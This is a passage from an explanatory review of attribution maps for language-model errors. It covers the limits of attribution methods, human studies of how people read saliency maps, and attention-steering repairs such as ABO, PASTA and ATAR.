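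The theorem doesn't rule out every inference about the baseline, however. In the table, the score exactly equals the effect of moving z to its baseline value. This equality fails when features interact, as it did for the repeated noun, but the effect of moving a feature to its baseline is a different question from how the model behaves near the input.

### What escapes the theorem

Some models are too simple for the theorem to apply. If a model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. For other models, the gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. This is of little help in measuring the effect of a noun, because replacing a word is not a small change.

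The theorem also doesn't apply when the developer runs the model repeatedly on edited inputs, because the developer then observes the behaviour directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can't change by more than the input does, and the developer wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. By the formula, five runs at random points would detect such an effect about 92% of the time and never falsely report one. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features together.

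The museum question is much easier to test because the list contains only two other nouns, so a developer can try both instead of sampling random points.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents another way around the theorem. The method learns scores for parts of the model, such as attention heads, from many pairs of prompts. At each step, it chooses a random number k, lets roughly the k highest-scoring parts work normally, and replaces the others' outputs with their outputs for the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to make the model more likely to keep its original answer. The final scores rank the parts by how much the answer depends on them.

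Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply because only the order of the scores matters, so the scores needn't sum to any particular value. They also optimise the ranking for its intended task, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The method leads a public benchmark for locating the computations behind a model's answers, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry, which is good evidence that it does this well. But the ranking describes how the model handles a kind of prompt, so it doesn't directly explain a particular wrong answer.

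Other methods escape only because their scores don't add up to the change in the model's output that they should explain. AttnLRP, which Tan and colleagues used, is one such method. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) found that Integrated Gradients can be another. The study used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks called experts. As the embeddings move from the baseline to the real prompt, the router switches experts abruptly, and gradients don't capture the resulting jumps. With 200 steps, the median gap between the total of the scores and the change in output was 47% of that change. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

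Nguyen correctly concludes that the theorem does not apply to Integrated Gradients on this model. This is no reason to trust the map more, because a method that fails the theorem's conditions may still be uninformative. Researchers need separate evidence that the method is informative.

### Five things to specify

Nguyen's main argument is that an attribution score for generated text has no fixed meaning. A classifier produces one output from one input, but a language model reads its own earlier words as input for the next one. An analyst therefore has to specify five things, which Nguyen calls an attribution contract. For the museum map, they could be:

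| Element | What the analyst specifies | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | Logit of "nine" minus logit of "two" |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | The generated words "The museum lent" |
| Output | The part of the answer to explain | The token "nine" |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, always taking the most probable token |
| Eligible features | The tokens that can receive scores | The tokens of the prompt |

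Words that stay fixed still take part in the calculation, but the method doesn't vary them and they get no score.

Nguyen tested how much these choices matter by applying Integrated Gradients to short answers to 120 factual questions. When every token could receive a score, formatting tokens received 36% of the total attribution, the model's own earlier words 29%, the question 25% and the general instructions 10%. Holding the generated words fixed also changed how the prompt tokens ranked, and on average nearly half of the top five were different.

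The rankings also depended on the choice of score. Rankings for a token's logit and for its log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57, although both scores describe the same token. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so a map of that difference avoids this problem.

Confusing two contracts can lead to what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. In his example, a developer investigates a summary that includes a fact missing from the source document. The developer maps the made-up word and finds that most of the attribution goes to the summary's preceding words and little to the source. The fallacy is to conclude from this that the source had nothing to do with the error and that the model's own text caused it.

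But the map shows which of all the available words helped to predict the next one, and preceding words nearly always do. To find out which parts of the source affected the made-up word, the developer has to keep the summary written so far fixed and score only the source. The two maps could also lead the developer to different remedies, such as changing how the model generates text or rewriting a passage in the source.

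Holding the answer's earlier words fixed can hide a source word's indirect influence. Suppose the source mentions a meeting in Geneva, and the model writes, "The Swiss meeting, held in Zurich". With the words before "Zurich" fixed, "Geneva" may score close to zero, even though the model probably wrote "Swiss" because of "Geneva", and "Swiss" made "Zurich" likely. Nguyen notes that such scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the text so far, not to everything that influenced the prediction. Explaining the whole phrase at once would include the influence of "Geneva" on "Swiss", but would mix it with the prompt's influence on every other word in the phrase.

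### Attribution across a reasoning trace

A more detailed approach explains each step of the generated text separately. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) does this for a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt and the generated text into units, such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time and measures how much less probable each later unit becomes, keeping the later text fixed.

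The measure is the average log-probability of the tokens in a unit. For each generated unit t, AttriCoT fits the equation

average log-probability of t = γₜ + Σᵢ aᵢₜ × (1 if unit i is present, 0 if not)

where the sum covers all earlier units and γₜ is a constant. The coefficient aᵢₜ is the score of unit i for unit t. Each removal shows the effect on all later units at once, so the default version needs only one forward pass per unit and one for the original text.

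Suppose that the museum model writes two sentences of reasoning before its answer. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Unit removed | "I need the number of clocks." | "The list gives nine." | "The museum lent nine clocks." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list in the prompt | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| The question | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "I need the number of clocks." | – | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "The list gives nine." | – | – | 2.0 |

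The question has a large effect on the first sentence of reasoning, which affects the second, which affects the answer. A map of the final answer alone does not show these steps. It corresponds to the last column, where the question scores only 0.1, which makes it look as if the model neglected the question. The mistake appears in "The list gives nine", so that is the step to investigate. The question's noun had reached the model's reasoning by then.

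AttriCoT keeps the later text fixed, so a score measures how surprising the same words would become, not what the model would have written instead. Without the question, for example, the model might have reasoned quite differently. Measuring that requires generating new text many times, which takes much more computation. Wei and colleagues accept this limit because they want to explain one particular answer.

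The equation also assumes that the effects of separate units add together. In the default version, without the optional penalty on large coefficients, each score is the drop in log-probability when one unit is removed, so two sentences that state the same fact can both score zero. Wei and colleagues also tried removing random pairs, which doubled the number of removals but improved their results on school mathematics problems by less than 1%. Such repetition may be rare, or the random pairs may seldom include the two sentences that matter, since a text of 50 units has 1,225 possible pairs and this version tries only 50.

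A reader also cannot get the question's total effect on the answer by multiplying the scores along a chain. The equation predicts a sentence's probability from whether earlier sentences are present, and making an earlier sentence less probable is not the same as removing it.

AttriCoT also has no contrast token, which limits its use in explaining errors. Removing the list may make "The list gives nine" less probable only because there is no longer a list to refer to. To learn why the model wrote "nine" instead of "two", a developer would have to score both versions of the sentence and compare them.

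Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT with four reasoning models on five sets of problems. They removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the log-probability of later text fell. On school mathematics, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger of two versions of its closest competitor, Thought Anchors, which measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because it measures nearly the same quantity AttriCoT uses to calculate its scores.

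Wei and colleagues also found that the prompt's influence changes during the reasoning. It was high at the beginning, fell as the model built on its own text, and generally rose again to a peak between about halfway and four-fifths of the way through. They suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer, but they haven't yet confirmed this. A noun's score can therefore depend on which generated token a developer chooses to explain, even if the model used the noun throughout.

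### The defence of narrow claims

Defenders of attribution can accept all these limits and reply that careful claims are still possible. A careful claim about the museum error might be that, with "The museum lent" held fixed, replacing the embedding of "nine" with zeros lowers the logit difference from 1.5 to 0.5. A developer can confirm this by running the model twice. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this claim, because the claim is only about the result of one specified change.

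Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, including what it means for a word to be absent and which baseline to use. They say researchers should report these assumptions along with the map. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their question precisely and then choose a method that answers it directly.

There is also evidence that maps can be useful for narrow questions. On the mixture-of-experts model, where the Integrated Gradients scores didn't add up properly, Nguyen tested whether they at least ranked the tokens well. Their ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens when he deleted the highest-scoring tokens, and for 78% when he started from a masked text and restored them. The size of the gap between the scores' sum and the correct total was only weakly related to success on these tests. A random ranking is easy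 to beat, but the result shows that a map can fail a mathematical condition and still identify influential tokens.

Yin and Neubig provide evidence for asking contrastive questions. They used sentences in which a grammar rule identifies the key word, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the singular noun "sketch" requires "doesn't" instead of "don't". Across 12 such patterns and two language models, contrastive maps generally matched the rules better than ordinary maps did. They also outperformed random scores in most cases, while ordinary maps didn't always do so. The advantage of contrastive maps tended to be larger when the key word was further from the word being predicted. However, the maps' agreement with grammar doesn't prove that the models relied on the same words.

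The defence works well for claims that a highlighted word influenced the answer. It works much less well for claims that the model neglected a word, because a precise and correct claim about deleting "clocks" doesn't show what would have happened if the model had used the word more. Swapping the noun for another gives better evidence, and a developer can do that without a map.

A map can still help a developer decide which words to swap. It helps little when a question has only one obvious noun to try, but it could save a lot of work on a computer-task record of 12,000 tokens. Even then, the developer can't rely on colour alone, because a neglected instruction may be as white as the thousands of tokens that don't matter.

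## How people read attribution maps

A map can help a developer decide which word to swap only if the developer reads it correctly. Researchers have asked people to use maps to predict a model's answers, change those answers, and judge whether they are right. Others have asked people how important a coloured word looks. Nearly all the models in these experiments were classifiers or older question-answering models, not models that write free text.

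### Predicting and changing a model's answers

If attribution maps explain a model, people who have studied its maps should be better at predicting its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One of their models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In the first test, the students studied 16 examples of the model's answers and predicted its answers to new sentences. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same answers again. In the second test, they saw the model's answer to one sentence and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

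Without explanations, the students predicted correctly about 62.7% of the time on the film reviews. Word scores from LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8.6 to +10.6, and none of the other four kinds of explanation had a clear effect either. The intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate benefit. But the experiment could detect a large benefit, since LIME improved predictions by 11.3 points when the model classified people's incomes from a table of personal data.

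In one failure, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". LIME had scored all three original words below 0.04, so a reader would expect the change to make little difference. Across all the kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 predictions were right.

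In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 online workers, about 25 per group, to guess whether a model would classify each hotel review as genuine or fake. After each guess, the workers edited the review to lower the model's confidence, without changing the experience it described. During the 20 training reviews, every group except the comparison group saw highlighted words, which the software updated after each edit. The 10 test reviews had no highlights. The table shows the results for a BERT model.

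| Group | Guesses right | Model's answer changed, training reviews | Model's answer changed, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of typical words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation made the guesses significantly better. Integrated Gradients helped people change the model's answers, but only while they could see the highlights. Two other groups saw word weights from a simple model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT, and one of them also saw the 20 words most typical of each class. That group did much better than the comparison group even without highlights. People seem to have learned more from a summary of the model's overall behavior than from maps of single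 reviews, but a developer investigating an error often has only such maps.

### How important a coloured word looks

People may also misread the scores themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences with the words in shades of red. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to a model. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, so the colours were the only information about the supposed model. Any other influence on the ratings came from the text, the display or the reader.

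Depth of colour affected the workers' ratings by far the most, so they mostly understood the maps. But they also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words fill a larger coloured area. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings too, which suggests workers mixed in their own view of what should matter. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why it would be important. Word length also distorted ratings in a study of 25 German speakers and in another of 60 people that used real Integrated Gradients scores.

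Some workers treated a very pale word as if it had no colour. One wrote about a name, "It probably didn't even notice the last name", although the colour was random. A reader could easily conclude the same about "clocks", which is almost white on the museum map. On that map, "two" and "school" have scores of the same size, −0.3 and +0.3, but the irrelevant "school" may look stronger than the key word "two" because it has twice as many letters.

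The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating task with sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores and 64 participants, a strongly coloured word could make the next word look more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". If they didn't form a phrase, a strongly coloured neighbour on either side made a word look less important. With SHAP scores and 36 participants, the pattern differed, and the influence within phrases came from the word on the right.

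These neighbour effects were much weaker than the effect of a word's own colour, and two of the three significant ones in the random-score experiment only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049). Neighbour effects are unlikely to make a deep red word look unimportant, but they could affect whether a reader calls a pale word neglected. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, but readers can still add their own opinion of a word.

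### Judging whether an answer is right

A developer may also hope a map will show which answers to distrust. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people questions about short passages and answers that supposedly all came from an AI system. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, without knowing how many were wrong. The study split them into nine groups, which saw different highlights or written explanations, or none.

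Pafla and colleagues asked people to judge whether answers were right or wrong. On the questions used for highlights, people who saw no highlights judged 79% of the answers correctly, compared with 81% for those shown highlights from Integrated Gradients, 73% for a form of LRP, and 72% for words that other people had highlighted. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that their study was too small to detect or rule out small effects. Across all nine groups, people accepted 95% of the right answers but also 48% of the wrong ones.

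People who trusted the system more tended to make more mistakes (a correlation of −0.38 between trust and performance). This is partly due to the study's design, because being suspicious helps when half the answers are wrong. People also found the machine-made maps less helpful than the human highlights but judged the answers no less accurately with the maps, so how helpful a map seems is a poor measure of how much it helps.

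Experiments with pictures have had mixed results on whether maps help people recognise errors. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), maps made people better at predicting a classifier's answers overall, but people were right about its errors less than half of the time. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), by contrast, maps helped people predict the model when it was wrong and hindered them when it was right. The maps in that study seem to have made people more willing to believe that the model could be wrong, which is different from helping them tell which answers were wrong.

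### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people read attribution maps of a large language model's answers. In the closest study, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues asked 166 people to compare two explanations of a fake-review classifier's decisions. One used LRP to highlight words, and a language model wrote the other, following instructions based on how people say they judge reviews.

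People preferred the written version, giving it an average of 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour it. These ratings measure only preference, since nobody had to predict the classifier's output or find a fault in it. The two ratings were so closely correlated that they may reflect a single overall impression. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly made better predictions with it. A fluent explanation could also persuade people without describing what the classifier did.

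Other recent work tests written explanations instead of maps. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes a study in which 28 volunteers used a language model's own explanations of its answers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the readers were five other language models, which had to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's unusual behaviour or mistakes. The model's ordinary explanations didn't improve their predictions. After the model was trained to explain itself better, its explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate.

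### Looking for a word to blame

None of these experiments tests the main risk in reading maps of errors, which is that any pale word the right answer depended on can look like the cause of the error. This can happen because a developer who maps a wrong answer already knows that it is wrong, and usually knows what the right answer depended on.

Readers could interpret the same attribution map differently depending on whether they think the model's answer is right. In an example from Pafla and colleagues, BERT was asked "What title was given to Genghis Khan posthumously?" and answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan". The map highlighted "posthumously declared" in the passage. A reader who knows the answer is wrong could say that the model relied on "posthumously" and did not use "title", while a reader who thinks it is right could take the same highlight as proof that the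 model found the relevant sentence.

Having several words to choose from makes the problem worse. Suppose that a prompt contains six words that a reader could defend as key, and that each has a 30% chance of looking pale, whether or not the answer is right. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one looks pale is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

The reader could then find a neglected word on 88% of maps, including maps of right answers. If the reader had to name one key word before seeing the map, they would find that word neglected on 30% of maps.

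Pafla and colleagues suspect a related bias, that people approve of maps highlighting the words they would have chosen themselves. They noticed this in their own reactions while preparing the maps. They have only indirect evidence of it from participants, who rated human highlights above Integrated Gradients for right answers but not for wrong ones.

Some evidence also suggests that knowing whether the model was right may influence readers less than feared. Hase and Bansal's students could see whether the model was right when they rated its explanations. On the film reviews, they gave an average of 4.44 out of 7 when it was right and 4.12 when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers had told them to ignore correctness, and rating an explanation is a different task from looking through it for the cause of an error.

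### A blind test

An experiment could control for hindsight by hiding from readers which answers were wrong:

1. Researchers collect right and wrong answers to similar prompts and make a contrastive map of each.
2. People who see only the prompts mark the key tokens.
3. The researchers add control maps, on which they have shuffled the scores among the words.
4. Other readers see the maps in random order, without the answers, and decide for each whether the model neglected a marked token.
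5. The researchers compare how often readers diagnose neglect on maps of wrong answers, maps of right answers and shuffled maps. They also swap the marked nouns to check whether the model used them.

The shuffled maps show how often readers diagnose neglect when the colours mean nothing. If readers diagnose it on 65% of the real maps and 60% of the shuffled ones, their diagnosis depends very little on the scores.

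Hiding the outcome from readers takes some care, because a mostly red map reveals a wrong answer. The researchers could remove the signs, but then readers couldn't see which answer a noun supported, and a bright "nine" in the museum prompt might still reveal the outcome. The researchers should therefore also ask readers to guess which answers were wrong. If the guesses are better than chance, the readers weren't fully blind. The experiment would also need roughly 90 maps of each kind to reliably distinguish a 70% rate of diagnosis from a 50% rate.

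No study found in the search used this whole procedure. Pafla and colleagues came closest, because they mixed right and wrong answers, hid which were which, and had 40 other people highlight words in advance. But they used those highlights as an alternative to the machine-made maps, and they asked readers whether an answer was right, not which word the model had neglected. Tan and colleagues gave their annotators only failures to label, and the annotators often disagreed at first about the pattern on a map.

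*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) describes another way to avoid hindsight, in which participants see the important parts of a picture bit by bit and have to say what it shows. A version for text could reveal the words of a prompt in order of their scores and ask readers to guess the model's answer before they see it.

### Choosing what to test next

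A map can be useful even if people misjudge its colours, as long as they use it to get ideas for experiments. Arora and colleagues' results with Integrated Gradients support this use, because people changed the model's answer more often when they could see the highlights. They could also see immediately whether an edit had worked, so a misleading colour led to one failed attempt rather than a false explanation.

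*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) recommends using attribution maps to explore a model's behaviour, not to explain it. It examines how researchers use maps of game-playing programs and criticises interpretations that no experiment could refute, such as the claim that a program noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. The claim that a model ignored "clocks" is easier to test, because swapping the noun can show that it is false. Pafla and colleagues similarly recommend presenting maps as a way to explore a text, especially a long one, and not as explanations.

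The map still has to be good, because people follow its colours whether or not it is. In Arora and colleagues' study, 57% of the LIME group's first deletions were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, but that group changed the model's answer no more often than people without highlights. With Integrated Gradients, 48% of first deletions were among the most strongly highlighted fifth, which made each of those words almost four times as likely as any other to be deleted first. People might have chosen some of these words anyway, but Arora and colleagues don't report how often people without highlights deleted them.

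This habit helps when a developer suspects that a word influenced the model too much. It hinders the search for a noun that the model neglected, because the words to test are then among the pale ones. The developer can avoid this problem by listing the key nouns before opening the map and swapping each one, whatever its colour. The map can then suggest which of the remaining words to test.

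## Repairs guided by attribution

If a model gave a wrong answer because a word had too little influence, increasing that word's influence should correct the answer. Such a repair can test whether neglect caused the error, whereas deleting the word can't, because the model was already making too little use of it. Researchers have tried repairs that change the prompt, the model's computation as it runs, or its training. Many of them work, but a repair can also correct the answer when the model hadn't neglected any word.

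### Changing the prompt

The simplest repair is to remove the tokens that the map marks as responsible. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this on 1,225 prompts that tend to make language models write toxic text. They used attribution methods to find the prompt tokens that most encouraged Mistral-7B to produce toxic words, and replaced those tokens with spaces. The toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.53 to 0.24 with their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), and to between 0.28 and 0.41 with three others.

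Like Tan and colleagues' masking test, this is evidence that the tokens influenced the output, not that the model neglected others.

In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced one token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with the word "negative". The share of negative continuations rose from 53.6% to 89.7% when they used ABO to choose the token, and to between 69.3% and 80.2% when they used other methods. The word "negative" probably has some of this effect wherever it appears. Replacing a random token would have shown how much the attribution scores added, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

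The effect of rewording a neglected instruction is just as hard to interpret. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested several wordings of an instruction to replace "she" and "he" with "they" in a biography. A shorter wording raised GPT-J's success rate from 39.9% to 56.5% but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 71.8% to 49.2%. A developer who rewords an instruction and gets a better answer may therefore have found only that the model is sensitive to wording. Clarke and colleagues saw an extreme case of this sensitivity when deleting any one of many tokens corrected GPT-5.2's answer.

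Marking the instruction as important did not reliably help either. LLaMA-7B's success rate fell to 39.1% with asterisks around the instruction and to 20.6% with quotation marks. These models date from 2021 and 2023, so newer ones may respond differently.

### Attention Bias Optimization

ABO changes how strongly the model draws on a token without editing the prompt. It takes the raw attention score Lᵢⱼ that position i gives to token j before the softmax, and adds a bias bⱼ that is the same in every head and layer:

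Lᵢⱼ → Lᵢⱼ + bⱼ

A bias of 1 multiplies a token's weight by e before the softmax rescales all the weights to add up to 1. A weight of 0.10 therefore becomes 0.10e / (0.10e + 0.90) ≈ 0.23.

To turn this into an attribution method, ABO searches for the biases that minimise

−log p(target token | prompt, b) + λ Σⱼ σ(bⱼ)

The first term gets smaller as the target token becomes more probable. In the second term, σ converts each bias to a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises large biases. Because of this penalty, only tokens that help produce the target should keep a high bias. The search starts from random values and takes 50 to 200 steps, and the final biases are the attribution scores.

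These scores show which tokens would make the target more probable if the model drew on them more, not which tokens the model relied on. This could help a developer diagnose neglect, for example by setting the target to "two" in the museum prompt and checking whether "clocks" gets a high score.

The scores are unreliable in long prompts, though. Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a password in irrelevant text and asked the model for it. In prompts of 1,000 tokens, ABO assigned 39% to 45% of its attribution to the instructions, the password sentence and the question, about twice as much as the best older method. In prompts of 10,000 tokens, that share fell to about 15%.

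For their error-correction experiment, they picked 50 school mathematics problems that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had got wrong by misreading or overlooking part of the text. They chose the critical tokens in each problem by hand, without using the scores, and added a positive bias to them. The model then answered 45 of the 50 correctly.

In one problem, 20% of a class of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model calculated 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% take hip-hop. With a bias on "remaining", it calculated 25% of 16 and correctly answered 60%.

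Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the errors came from attentional oversight rather than deficiencies in the model. The 90% success rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They selected errors that looked like misreadings, so the figure doesn't apply to errors in general. The people who chose which tokens to bias also knew what the model had missed, so the bias was a kind of hint. The paper doesn't report any attempts with a bias on other words. It also doesn't report any second attempts without a bias, which might have corrected some of the answers.

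The missing comparison matters because emphasis can evidently change an answer without correcting an oversight, as another of their experiments shows. They put three contradictory sentences in a prompt, giving the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", and the model answered "Yin", which came first. As they increased the bias on the second sentence, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and "Vin" became the answer. The original answer wasn't an oversight, because the prompt gave no reason to prefer one password over another.

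Some of the printed examples also raise doubts about what counted as a correction. The paper shows six problems, including the one about dance, and only three clearly change from a wrong answer to a right one:

- An employee earns 600 a month and gets three yearly raises of 10% of her initial salary. Her annual salary should then be 9,360, but the "corrected" answer is 10,541.52, the result of four compound raises.
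- In a problem about a doorbell, the final answer is 605 both with and without the bias.
- A problem about jelly beans, as printed, supports the model's original answer of 3,000 and not the "corrected" 4,000. The question may contain a copying mistake.

### Steering attention with PASTA

Zhang, Singh and colleagues had developed an earlier way to emphasise part of a prompt, which they call PASTA. The user marks the important tokens, and the method reduces the attention weights of all the others in selected heads. If Aᵢⱼ is the original weight, the new one is

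- Aᵢⱼ / Cᵢ for a marked token
- 0.01 × Aᵢⱼ / Cᵢ for any other token

where Cᵢ makes the new weights add up to 1. If the marked tokens had a total weight of 0.10, the rest shrinks from 0.90 to 0.009, and the marked tokens end up with 0.10 / 0.109 ≈ 0.92. In that head, this is the same as an ABO bias of about 4.6 on each marked token.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues chose the heads by steering one at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keeping those that ranked highly on all the tasks. Steering every head of LLaMA-7B gave worse results on one task than no steering, probably because the model lost too much of the other information in the prompt.

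The table shows the percentage of successes on each task when the heads were chosen without using that task.

| Task | Marked part | LLaMA-7B, unsteered | LLaMA-7B, steered | GPT-J, unsteered | GPT-J, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a person's occupation in JSON: valid format | Instruction | 60.0 | 88.2 | 28.8 | 46.7 |
| Same task: correct occupation | Instruction | 54.9 | 49.1 | 25.1 | 34.7 |
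| Replace "she" and "he" with "they" | Instruction | 71.8 | 83.7 | 39.9 | 91.6 |
| Identify an occupation from a biography | First sentence | 87.4 | 93.5 | 72.8 | 80.8 |
| Prefer a new fact to an old one | New fact | 58.5 | 98.8 | 42.1 | 99.5 |

These large improvements make it plausible that the models had given the instructions too little weight. But PASTA doesn't first diagnose why a model failed. The user marks the same part of every prompt, and the method keeps whichever attention heads raise the success rate, regardless of why they do.

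The results for new facts are particularly hard to interpret. A prompt might state that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player but is now a baseball player, and then ask about his profession. The marked part contains the answer, so steering might work by making the model repeat it, as in the password experiment. Marking the old fact instead would test this. If the model then answered "basketball player" just as reliably, steering would be determining the answer, whether or not the model had neglected the new fact. The main experiments don't include this comparison.

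Emphasising one part of a prompt can also make a model neglect another. With steering, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON more often but gave the correct occupation less often. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues included the JSON task in choosing which of GPT-J's attention heads to steer, 91.5% of its outputs were valid JSON, but only 18.6% had the correct occupation.

### Steering during a chain of reasoning

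PASTA emphasises the same tokens throughout the answer, although a model may need different information at each step of a calculation. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) introduces ATAR, a method that changes the emphasis as the model works. The model writes one step of a plan, carries it out, and then writes the next. ATAR emphasises the original question while the model writes a step, and both the question and that step while the model carries it out.

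The emphasis gets stronger when the model is less sure of its words. If the m tokens of a step have probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the strength is

ω × (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₘ) / m

up to a fixed limit, where ω is the basic strength. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a strength of about 4.1ω, compared with 1.1ω if all three had probabilities of 0.9. Low confidence can come from neglecting the question, but also from the difficulty of the problem, so ATAR doesn't need any evidence of neglect to increase the emphasis.

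By default, ATAR uses Selective Prompt Anchoring, which adjusts the logits rather than changing the attention weights directly. It runs the model a second time with the chosen tokens masked, then uses the difference between the two runs' logits to strengthen those tokens' effect on the output. This could help a model that gives a word too little weight. But if masking "clocks" leaves the logits unchanged, there is no effect to strengthen, so the technique can't help if the model ignores the word completely.

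ATAR was more accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning for all six models on all six benchmarks, by 0.3 to 15.4 percentage points. Repeating the question in the prompt, a much simpler remedy, helped in 26 of the 36 cases, but by an average of only 0.7 points. Zhang, Tian and Zhang also ran two of the models with the same plan format but no steering, to separate the effect of steering from that of planning. Steering added 5.4 points on average.

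Part of that gain made up for harm from the plan format. Using the plan format without steering, Phi-4-mini scored 78.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 84.5% using ordinary reasoning. Steering raised the score to 88.0%, which is 9.2 points above the unsteered plan but only 3.5 above ordinary reasoning.

The experiments also varied which text the method emphasised. AQuA contains multiple-choice mathematics problems, and T4D tests whether a model can predict sensible actions from what a character believes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

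| Emphasised text | AQuA, Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA, Phi-4-mini | T4D, Llama-3.1-8B | T4D, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 58.7 | 35.3 | 38.8 |
| Question, at constant strength | 48.0 | 62.6 | 38.2 | 48.5 |
| Current plan step | 40.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 | 47.3 |
| Question and current plan step | 55.5 | 68.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 |

On AQuA, emphasising only the plan step made both models much worse, so emphasis doesn't help for every choice of text. But for Phi-4-mini on T4D, emphasising the question raised accuracy by 9.7 points and emphasising the plan step raised it by 8.5. A researcher who had emphasised only the question might have concluded that the model had been underusing it. The comparison is imperfect because the strength of the emphasis and the amount of emphasised text also vary between the rows.

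#### Secretary or analyst?

Zhang, Tian and Zhang illustrate the benefit of steering with the sentence "The secretary came to the analyst's office and helped her to book a flight." The task is to identify whom "her" refers to. The unsteered model chose the secretary, on the grounds that the pronoun refers to the subject of the sentence, while the steered model correctly chose the analyst. The researchers suggest that the unsteered model may have focused too much on the subject.

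The two answers don't establish this, because there is no attribution map or other measure of what the model used. The unsteered model mentioned the analyst's office in its reasoning but applied a false rule about pronouns. ATAR emphasised the whole question, which contains both "secretary" and "analyst", so its success doesn't show that the model had given too little weight to either word. The steered model's reasoning isn't much better. The model wrongly called "her" a possessive pronoun and asserted without argument that it refers to the analyst.

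Four models answered more of the 250 questions about ambiguous pronouns correctly with ATAR than with ordinary reasoning, but Phi-4 (176 instead of 180) and Phi-4-mini (152 instead of 162) answered fewer correctly.

#### The errors that remained

Zhang, Tian and Zhang examined 300 wrong answers that the models gave despite the steering. They attributed 42% to faulty reasoning, 30% to misunderstanding the problem, 21.5% to calculation mistakes, and 6.5% to a bad plan.

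In one problem that the model misunderstood, a price cut allows Anna to buy "5 more articles" for $300. The model wrote an equation in which she buys six, so it used the 5 but treated the increase as almost the total. In a problem where its reasoning was faulty, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. The model described all this correctly, but it treated any necessary condition as a cause and so concluded that the black wire caused the short circuit.

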